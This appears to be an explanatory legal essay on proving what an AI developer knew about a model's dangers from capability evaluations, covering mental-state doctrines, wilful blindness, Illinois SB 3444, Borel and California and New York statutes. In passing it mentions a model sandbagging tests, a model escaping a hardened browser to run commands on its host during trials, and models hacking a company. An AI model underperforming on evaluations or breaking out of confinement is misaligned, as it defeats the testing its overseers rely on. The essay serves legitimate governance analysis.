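# Establishing What an AI Developer Knew About a Model's Dangers from Ambiguous Evaluation Results

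## Background: dangerous-capability tests and what "knowing" means in law

Companies that build the most capable AI models run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a given dangerous task, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people or carrying out a cyberattack on critical computer systems. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. If the model later contributes to a disaster, the same results become evidence. Courts and regulators treat a company that foresaw a harm more harshly than one that should have foreseen it, and a company that could not have foreseen it may owe nothing.

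Developers usually run these tests under a published policy. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had such policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. California requires large developers to publish a policy of this kind, called a "frontier AI framework".

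### How an evaluation runs

OpenAI's procedure is a convenient example because the company has published both its rules, in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a detailed account of how it applied them to GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026.

Testing begins with a threat model, which describes who might do severe harm with the model's help and how. The company then derives a threshold from it, stated in words. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The next level, "Critical", covers abilities that would make a new kind of threat possible. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews and approves the threat models.

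Evaluators use proxy tasks for the biology threshold because testing it directly would mean asking novices to make a pathogen. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the know-how that textbooks leave out, so it gave Astra four tests of these abilities. One consists of 322 virology questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

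How well a test result indicates real danger depends a good deal on the choice of proxy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that answers 60% of a question set correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but the problems real attackers face do not come from a question set.

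Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. OpenAI's rules call for the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. If the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), evaluators should also consider training the model further on the dangerous task, as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Weak elicitation can miss some of the model's ability, and so can a test on which the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms.

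Then the evaluators score the answers and compare the score with a threshold set in advance. OpenAI based its threshold for the virology test on the scores of 36 virologists SecureBio had recruited. Their mean score was 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that up to 31% and used it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. On a second test, 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the expert threshold was 54% and Astra scored 41.36%. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, though OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. The company concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

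That word shows how far a score can be from an admission. OpenAI calls its lines "indicative thresholds": crossing one suggests that a model may have reached the capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it publishes to meet Californian and European rules, the company states that some tests can help rule a threshold out but cannot establish that a model has reached it. It also states that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that they were. So a "High" label may record a belief about the model, or only a decision to act as if the belief were true. (Statistical error in the scores adds a further layer of doubt.)

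OpenAI's evaluation staff, who see the raw results first, compile them into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or an outside laboratory study. For a model over a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse it. Employees may request a summary of the results and the recommendation. The public gets the system card, from which the company may cut sensitive details. A plaintiff's lawyer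 would probably look first for another document OpenAI writes at some point in this process, which explains why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report covering its models together every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, are ordinarily told of the decision promptly after it is made. However, they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. At least 200 employees see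 the unredacted final report. In a dispute over who knew of a danger, there would therefore be many potential witnesses at Anthropic, though its directors could often say that they were told after the decision had been made.

### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The usual American ranking for crimes comes from the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template statute, and civil courts use much of the same vocabulary. Strict liability sits below these mental states and requires none of them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes several ways a developer might become liable, and the negligence example below adapts one of them.

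| State of mind | What it means | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The developer acts in order to cause the harm | A company tunes a model for break-ins and supplies it to a gang so that the gang can shut down a hospital |
| Actual knowledge | The developer is aware of the fact at issue | Staff tell executives that a customer is attacking hospitals with the model, and the executives keep the account open |
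| Recklessness | The developer goes ahead despite awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk | Executives read that a model may well help novices make a pathogen, and release it without new safeguards to meet a launch date |
| Negligence | The developer fails to take the care a reasonable developer would take, whatever it actually knew | A company releases a model without careful tests for misuse, and a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm |
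| Strict liability | The developer caused the harm; nobody has to prove knowledge or carelessness | A company tests well and installs the best safeguards available, and still pays when its model carries out an attack |

The law can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. For example, a manager might see an early result suggesting that a model can build working cyberattacks, then cancel the follow-up test to keep the answer out of the company's files. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required both the belief and the deliberate avoidance, to distinguish wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. A company that never thought of running the test is not wilfully blind, though it may well be negligent.

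Constructive knowledge ranks much lower, despite its name. The law attributes it to someone who would have learned a fact through reasonable inquiry, which is what lawyers mean by "should have known". Suppose that other laboratories had published a cheap method that would have revealed a model's ability in an afternoon, and the developer did not use it. A court could treat the developer as having known about the ability, even though it did not. Because the test is what a reasonable developer would have done, constructive knowledge is close to negligence.

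Knowledge is harder to establish for a company than for a person, because a company has no mind. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learned in the course of their jobs, but American courts differ on whether a prosecutor may combine what different employees knew. For example, an evaluator may know that a test was weak while an executive knows only that the model passed it.

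### Three things a developer may know

A claim that a developer "knew" is incomplete unless it specifies what the developer knew. The developer may have known that the model had an ability, that the ability was dangerous in use, or that the safeguards were inadequate. Proving one of these does not by itself prove the others.

Astra's cyber testing shows how a developer's awareness of an ability builds up. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. OpenAI based this conclusion on several days of test results and on expert assessments, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security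 requirements. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), the company believed that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. Between the two announcements, OpenAI was aware of a serious possibility that Astra had a Critical ability. That is enough awareness for recklessness if a company ignores the possibility, but it would be hard to call it actual knowledge of the ability.

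Whether an ability is dangerous depends on who has the model and what else they lack. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, offers a useful definition: a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Two studies it describes show the gap. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A developer holding just these two results would know that its model helps people write protocols, and would have some reason to doubt that novices could carry them out. (It would have much less reason to doubt that a trained virologist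 could.)

Safeguards raise a separate question of fact. OpenAI released Astra saying it believed its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also knew that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, in which someone tries to trick the model into helping, up from 59% for its predecessor. The model therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve. That figure alone does not establish that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, because the safeguards also include separate classifiers and monitors. A claimant would need evidence about the whole set of protections.

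A developer's own announcements can determine which of these facts the parties dispute. OpenAI has declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so in a lawsuit over a cyberattack it could hardly deny the ability or the danger, and the parties would argue about the safeguards instead. If a developer had placed its model below every threshold, they would first argue about whether the model had the ability.

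### What turns on it

Compensation does not usually depend on whether the developer actually knew of the danger. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a developer owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people its activities foreseeably endanger, and pays damages if it breaches that duty and causes injury. What the developer knew still matters, because courts may excuse a developer when a third party misused the model in an unforeseeable way, and internal warnings make it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

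Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and negligence is enough for only a few. In most American states, punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, also require a guilty state of mind. California, for example, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Conscious disregard of other people's safety can count as malice, but for a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been party to it. A warning that reached only the evaluation team may therefore support an ordinary negligence claim but not punitive damages, whereas the same warning could support both if it reached the chief executive.

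Fines often follow a similar scale, since many statutes require judges to weigh the offender's culpability. Some statutes make knowledge a condition of any penalty. For example, when a company breaks one of the US Federal Trade Commission's rules on deceptive practices, the agency can seek civil penalties only if the company actually knew that its conduct was unlawful or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew.

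Whether a public statement was deceptive can also depend on what the developer knew. Suppose a system card describes a model as below a threshold, while the internal report records only that the tests were inconclusive. For common-law fraud, the claimant must generally show that the company knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because the exemption requires reasonableness as well as good faith, a developer that sincerely believed its system card could still lose if no competent evaluator would have trusted the tests behind it.

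### Three views of what the law should require

On the first view, the law should penalise a developer only if it actually knew of the danger, counting wilful blindness as knowledge, or recklessly went ahead despite the risk. On the second, the law should judge a developer by what adequate testing would have shown, whether or not it ran the tests. On the third, a developer should pay for the harm its model causes, regardless of what the developer knew or could have found out.

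## The first view: penalise only developers who knew of the danger or were reckless

Criminal courts have long reasoned this way. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had gathered spent bomb casings on an Air Force range and sold them for scrap. The trial judge had refused to let the jury consider whether the man believed the Air Force had abandoned the casings. Justice Robert Jackson called the link between crime and intention "no provincial or transient notion". In his view, punishment presupposes that a person could choose between right and wrong and chose wrong, which someone mistaken about the facts has not done.

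A developer can be mistaken in the same way. Suppose its staff test a model, argue about what the scores mean, and conclude in good faith that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. If a novice then makes one with the model's help, the staff got a hard scientific question wrong, and on the first view that is no reason to penalise them or their employer.

Supporters also distrust hindsight, and psychological experiments give them some reason to. Judge Ralph Winter wrote in *Joy v. North* (1982) that "after-the-fact litigation is a most imperfect device to evaluate corporate business decisions". He was defending the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith. Lengerich, a critic of the earlier California AI safety bill SB 1047, raised a similar worry about penalties for perjury. He asked in Bloomberg Law's *AI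 Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* how anyone could prove that his reading of future risk would be "the same as that of an unknown judge and jury in 10 years". Evaluation results are especially vulnerable to hindsight. A developer may hold dozens of results for one model, and after an attack the lawyers will show the jury the alarming one. The jury may never see equally alarming results from models that did no harm.

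Another argument is that nobody yet agrees on what careful testing looks like. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, attributes a version of this argument to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who thinks AI norms are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. If experts disagree about how much elicitation is enough, a jury may have to invent its own answer to what a "reasonable developer" would have done.

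These arguments support limits on punishment much better than limits on compensation. Morissette faced a criminal conviction. The business judgment rule mainly protects directors from their own shareholders, who chose to invest, whereas the victims of an attack had no say in the model's release. There may be good reasons for a developer to bear the loss even if it is blameless. Existing law mostly respects this distinction, since it requires a guilty mind for serious crimes and punitive damages but not for ordinary compensation. Extending the first view to compensation is a much bigger step, which an Illinois senator proposed in 2026.

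### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and met two publication conditions. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A model counted as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations or its computing cost exceeded $100 million.

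To meet the first condition, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it before release. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and disclose whether the developer used outside evaluators. The second condition was a transparency report at release, summarising the test results and what the developer had done about any risks. The developer could redact both documents to protect security or trade secrets. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests and did not require an outside audit.

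Suppose a careless developer runs a few cheap tests with little elicitation, sincerely concludes that its model is below every threshold, and publishes a summary. A group then uses the model to make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could argue that a careful developer would have tested harder. SB 3444 would have barred that claim. Oddly, if the attack had injured or killed only 99 people and caused less than $1 billion of damage, the bill's protection would not have applied and the victims could have sued for negligence. The protection also would not have covered a cyberattack that human hackers directed.

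The drafting was loose in other places. The bill did not define "recklessly", and it let a developer skip both publications if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The word "reasonably" brings back the question of what the developer should have known, which the shield otherwise avoids. A developer that had a similar protocol could also agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for AI models, or sign a testing agreement with a US federal agency. It would then be "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection, including the condition about recklessness. Read literally, the bill would have let a reckless developer keep its protection by signing up to the European rules, though a court would more likely have read these options as replacing only the publications.

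OpenAI testified for the bill, but the two representatives cited in PPC Land (2026) did not make the argument about blame. Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's Global Affairs team warned against inconsistent state rules. The spokesperson Jamie Radice said that OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available.

Opponents concentrated on what the public would lose. Anthropic, which opposed the bill, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Weil thought the publication duties were too weak a requirement to exchange for almost total protection, and told Politico that developers need the threat of liability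 to make them worry about extreme risks. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on fault, let alone on intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Lior's comparison is persuasive only if AI development counts as a highly dangerous activity, which is disputed.

The public may agree with them, though the evidence is thin. According to press extracts in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the question was about exemption in general, and respondents might have answered differently about a shield that reckless developers would lose.

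In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports Niedermeyer's explanation that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had stayed silent on the safe harbor, which some people took for endorsement. The explanation is hard to accept in full, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were both supporting a different Illinois bill, which requires outside audits. The governor signed it in July, according to Zimmermann (2026), *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. In August, after OpenAI's models had hacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to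 strengthen its AI safety law, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Cunningham had already conceded in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief, and said Illinois would keep holding corporations responsible for negligence. The legislative history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows no committee vote. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May.

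### When a developer chooses not to know

If liability depends on awareness, a developer could try to stay unaware. Courts address this with the doctrine of wilful blindness. The traditional reason for it is that people who shield themselves from clear evidence are as culpable as people who actually know (judgment quoted in Blackman, 2011, *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*).

In *Global-Tech Appliances*, the Hong Kong company Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to Sunbeam for the American market. It had chosen a fryer sold overseas, knowing it would have no US patent markings. It also hired an attorney to check for patent problems but did not disclose that the design was a copy. The Supreme Court considered that silence even more telling than the copying. A jury could infer that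 Pentalpha believed SEB probably had a patent and had deliberately avoided finding out.

Those two inferences match the two parts of the test, which are belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate action to avoid learning of it. A lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* explains that the Supreme Court rejected this weaker test because a known risk is less than a high probability and indifference does not require active effort to avoid the truth.

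Suppose a developer plans a three-week trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. After a pilot goes badly, the head of evaluations writes to a vice-president that the full trial will almost certainly put the model over the biology threshold. The vice-president cancels it, replying that the company does not need that result on file. This is probably wilful blindness. The reply is good evidence that the vice-president shared the belief, and the vice-president cancelled the trial deliberately to avoid confirming it.

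Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the head of evaluations had put the chance at 30%, the doctrine would not apply, because it requires belief in a high probability. If the vice-president had cancelled the trial on the grounds that it was expensive and would finish after the release date, a claimant would have to prove that these grounds were a pretext. If the laboratory had never planned the trial, it would be wilfully blind only if someone had proposed one and the laboratory had refused in order to avoid learning the result. A developer that gave an outside evaluator a weakened version of its model, without saying so, and then relied on the favourable report would be doing much what Pentalpha did with its attorney.

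The developer's best defence might be that the test would not have established whether the model was dangerous. Pentalpha could have confirmed the patent with a proper search, but a capability evaluation usually produces only more evidence, and a developer who cancels an uninformative test has hardly avoided "learning of" a fact. This defence would be stronger if the cancelled test was a set of multiple-choice questions than if it was a trial with real novices.

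Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that courts should not stretch a statute that requires knowledge. A strict version of the first view would follow Kennedy, and a developer could avoid the penalty by cancelling a test that would have revealed the danger. Most supporters of the view have good reason to accept the majority's rule instead, because deliberately avoiding the truth is itself blameworthy. The question would rarely have mattered under SB 3444, because the Court ranked wilful blindness above recklessness, and a wilfully blind developer would presumably have lost the shield for being reckless.

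### When different employees know different things

In the example of the cancelled trial, one vice-president both holds the belief and has the power to cancel. In large companies, knowledge and authority are often split between people. An evaluator may know that a software fault crippled the model's tools during a test, a support engineer may know that customers are getting expert laboratory advice from the model, and the executive who approves the release may know only that the model passed.

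The leading American case on adding such pieces together is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another a second part and another a third, the bank "knows them all". The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that a company should not escape liability just because it divides its work, and with it knowledge, among its employees.

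Critics think that this attributes a guilty mind to a company whose employees were all innocent. Two lawyers, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, argued in 1997 that later courts had misread the case. They saw it as closer to wilful blindness, because the evidence suggested that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fraud verdict against SAIC, a government contractor, partly because the instructions had let the jury combine what different employees knew, even if none of them was aware of any falsehood. The court regarded this combined knowledge as a loose kind of constructive knowledge.

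The critics seem right for the purposes of the first view. If the evaluator, the engineer and the executive never spoke, nobody at the company knew that the release was dangerous. The company may have had a terrible reporting system, which is a good argument that it was negligent. The case for combining what each person knew is stronger if managers separated the teams to keep the executive ignorant, but wilful blindness already covers that situation.

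Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposed replacing these doctrines' guesswork with a number. Perrier was mainly thinking of companies that use AI to search and analyse their own information. For any fact, each procedure a company could use to establish it gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost)

The cost can be measured in time, and the reference cost is what is reasonable in the circumstances. With a reference time of 10 days, a one-day test with a 10% error rate scores 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82. The company's score for the fact is the score of the best procedure available to it. If this exceeds a threshold that depends on the legal context, the company had constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge requires that it also ran the procedure. Perrier treats the deliberate refusal to run an easy, reliable test as evidence of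 wilful blindness, and gives the example of a drug company manager who tells a data scientist not to check a suspected side effect.

The formula is useful for that last purpose because it helps a court assess how easily the company could have found out. AI developers could often have found out very easily, since their models can search years of test logs in minutes. The formula works less well for actual knowledge. A 180-day laboratory trial with a 5% error rate scores only 0.05 on the same scale, so a company that had paid for the trial and read the result might not count as knowing it. Scoring the time it takes to look up the finished report could fix this. The error rate is a deeper problem, because nobody can observe how often a test of dangerous capabilities is wrong about real attacks. Perrier also suggests that releasing a high-stakes system with no validation at all could be evidence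 of recklessness. That may be true if executives knew the danger of skipping validation. Otherwise the score shows what the company could have known, which is the concern of the second view.

### A recorded chance of 20 or 30 per cent

Most real disputes will probably involve a developer that knew its model might be dangerous. Suppose executives read an internal report that estimates a 25% chance that their model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, and then release the model. They did not know that the model had this ability, and 25% is not the high probability that wilful blindness requires. The first view would therefore penalise them only if they were reckless.

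Under the Model Penal Code, knowingly running a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless only if it is also a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The Code sets no minimum percentage. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for four justices that the risk need not come close to being likely, and gave the example of speeding through a crowded area. Someone who plays Russian roulette by firing at another person takes a one-in-six chance, about 17%, of shooting them, and most people would call that reckless. So a 20 or 30% risk is not in itself too low to count as reckless.

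But the 25% in the report is the chance that the model has an ability, and the harm depends on several further events. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone tries to use the model for such an attack, and a 5% chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards and succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.05, or about 1 in 800. These figures are invented, but a developer's lawyers would offer similar ones to argue that the risk was insubstantial. The claimant's lawyers would reply that a 1-in-800 chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people amounts to an average of 12.5 deaths. Courts generally consider the severity of a harm as well as its likelihood, so the claimant would have a serious argument even at these odds.

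Much would then depend on how the company responded to the number. A developer that read "25%", treated the model as over the threshold and strengthened its safeguards took the risk into account, and would be difficult to call reckless even if the safeguards later failed. This is an advantage of the precautionary approach OpenAI took with Astra's biology results. Recklessness looks provable if the developer read the same number and changed nothing, because it would have trouble explaining why the risk was justified when another month of testing might have resolved the doubt.

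The definition of recklessness matters most when nobody recorded an estimate of the risk. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court said that criminal law generally requires awareness of the risk, while civil law generally also covers a risk "so obvious that it should be known". SB 3444 did not specify which meaning it used. Under the criminal meaning, a developer whose staff never wrote down an estimate would be much harder to sue than one whose staff did. Staff would therefore have a reason to keep estimates out of their reports. Under the civil meaning, a claimant could rely on the test results themselves.

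Even a recorded 25% may be only the evaluators' opinion. An executive who sincerely thought the risk was nearer 2% did not consciously disregard a 25% risk. A written record of that disagreement, made before the release and with reasons, would be good evidence of an honest mistake, but a jury would have little reason to believe a 2% estimate that first appeared in the executive's testimony.

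## The second view: hold developers to what adequate testing would have shown

On the second view, a company could lose its case even if its executive sincerely believed the risk was 2%. The court would ask what a careful developer would have concluded after adequate tests, and would treat the company as having known that.

The argument for this rule starts with the developer's control over testing. The developer decides which abilities to test, how hard to try to elicit them and when to stop, and before release nobody outside can examine the model without the developer's permission. If sincere ignorance were a defence, skipping a test would often improve the developer's legal position, and a competitor that tested thoroughly would face more legal risk as well as more expense. The people an attack might kill cannot protect themselves by testing the model.

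The rule would also spare courts some guesswork about motives. It would hardly matter why the vice-president in the earlier example cancelled the laboratory trial, because the court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have run the trial and what it would probably have shown. The rule suits compensation and civil penalties better than criminal punishment.

### Borel and the duty to test

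American courts have held manufacturers to a rule like this for decades. A well-known example is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under Texas law. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969, developed the lung disease asbestosis and then cancer, and died before the trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968, but one of their expert witnesses agreed that the danger of asbestos dust was common knowledge in the 1930s. None of the manufacturers had ever tested what their products did to insulation workers.

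The court held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". Experts keep up with research in their field, so the court presumed that the manufacturers knew what the research had found. The court thought the duty of a manufacturer to test its own product was even more important. This research had to be "commensurate with the dangers involved", and a manufacturer could not simply wait for others to warn of them. The court also put the burden on each manufacturer to show that what it had done was proportionate to this duty.

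The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of insulation workers in naval shipyards, in which researchers found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. However, 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes at least ten years to show. When other researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers in a study published in 1965, they found signs of the disease in almost half. An expert reading the 1945 survey would have seen that it could not rule out the danger, and the researchers had warned that steady exposure to heavy dust would have produced many more cases. A court could reason the same way about a developer that relied on a low score from a test that was unlikely to detect the capability it was meant to measure.

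The jury cleared every manufacturer of gross negligence but set the damages at $79,436, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Borel's widow would probably have received nothing under a rule that required recklessness.

*Borel* is an imperfect precedent for AI. It was a product liability case, and van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. Borel was also a user, whom a proper warning might have protected, whereas the victims of a biological attack will not have read the system card, and a criminal's decision comes between them and the developer. These differences matter less than they might seem to. The Fifth Circuit described its test for a failure to warn as essentially the same as negligence, which applies to AI developers whether or not a model is a product. Courts also tend to excuse a defendant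 for a criminal's misuse only if it was unforeseeable, and AI companies have been warning about this kind of misuse for years.

More importantly, the duty covers only dangers that were reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable. A claimant therefore has to show both that the developer's tests were poor and that better tests would have revealed the danger. AI claimants may find this easier than asbestos workers did, because if the developer has kept the model, an expert can test it again years later with more effort. The expert would have to use methods that were available at the time of release, since the developer could not have used later ones.

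### What a reasonable AI developer would do

Writing in 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose AI. A court that had to decide how much testing was enough might start from Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. On Hand's formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

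B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that another month of elicitation would cost $5 million, and that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would reveal an ability in time to prevent an attack causing $100 billion of harm. The expected saving is $10 million, so a reasonable developer would do the work. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real probability with much confidence. Still, the formula gives a reason to spend heavily on tests for catastrophic abilities, and also a reason to stop eventually, because each further month is less likely to turn up anything new.

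*Coverage.* The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, required developers to describe in their protocols how they would test whether the risk of critical harm would increase if someone misused the model, modified it, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model. Legislators later dropped this list, but it is still a good guide to how a model in an attacker's hands can differ from the one tested. How much of the list a developer needs to cover depends on how it releases the model. Tests of modification matter most for a company that publishes its weights, and much less for one that keeps them on its own servers and sells no customisation.

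A sensible benchmark for elicitation effort is the effort that the attackers in the developer's own threat model would make. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, takes roughly this approach. If the developer is worried about novices, a few weeks of work with good prompts and ordinary tools might be enough. If it is worried about a well-funded group of virologists, it should give people with similar skills longer to work with the model. In either case, testing a version that still refuses dangerous questions would rarely be adequate, because attackers find ways around refusals. OpenAI's rules call for testing a version that almost never refuses, so other developers would struggle to argue that doing so is impractical.

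*Repeat testing.* A model can become more dangerous after its release because the developer updates it or gives it new tools, or because users discover better ways to prompt it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) requires large developers to explain how they decide when they have changed a model enough to need a new public report. An expert's duty to keep up with research would go further. If another laboratory published an inexpensive method for drawing out hidden abilities, a reasonable developer would try it on models it had already released. A company that hosts its model could then restrict access if necessary, but one that had published the weights could do little except warn people.

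### False statements in California and New York

The statutes that come closest to the second view differ in what they penalise and how heavily.

| Law | Who faces a penalty | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was both sincere and reasonable | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
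| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | A large developer that knowingly makes a false or materially misleading statement in or about its required documents | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 101 | A provider of a general-purpose model that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

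California's ban does not contain the word "knowingly" or any similar term, so a developer's state of mind matters only through the exemption for sincere and reasonable statements. Suppose a system card states that a model cannot give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. The evaluation staff believe this, but they tested a version that refused most of the questions, and they counted each refusal as a sign that the model lacked the ability. If the statement turns out to be false, the exemption will not protect the developer, because no reasonable evaluator would have drawn that conclusion from those results. The exemption would also fail if the results supported a reassuring statement but the executive who published it believed it was false.

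The exemption was a late addition to the bill. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing independent audits. Without the exemption, a developer could have been penalized for a false statement that it had every reason to believe, a result closer to the third view.

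SB 53 regulates what developers say about their tests much more than how well they test. A company that runs two cursory tests and describes them accurately, including their weaknesses, has not misled anyone. The company must also follow a frontier AI framework, but it writes that framework itself. This duty is at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

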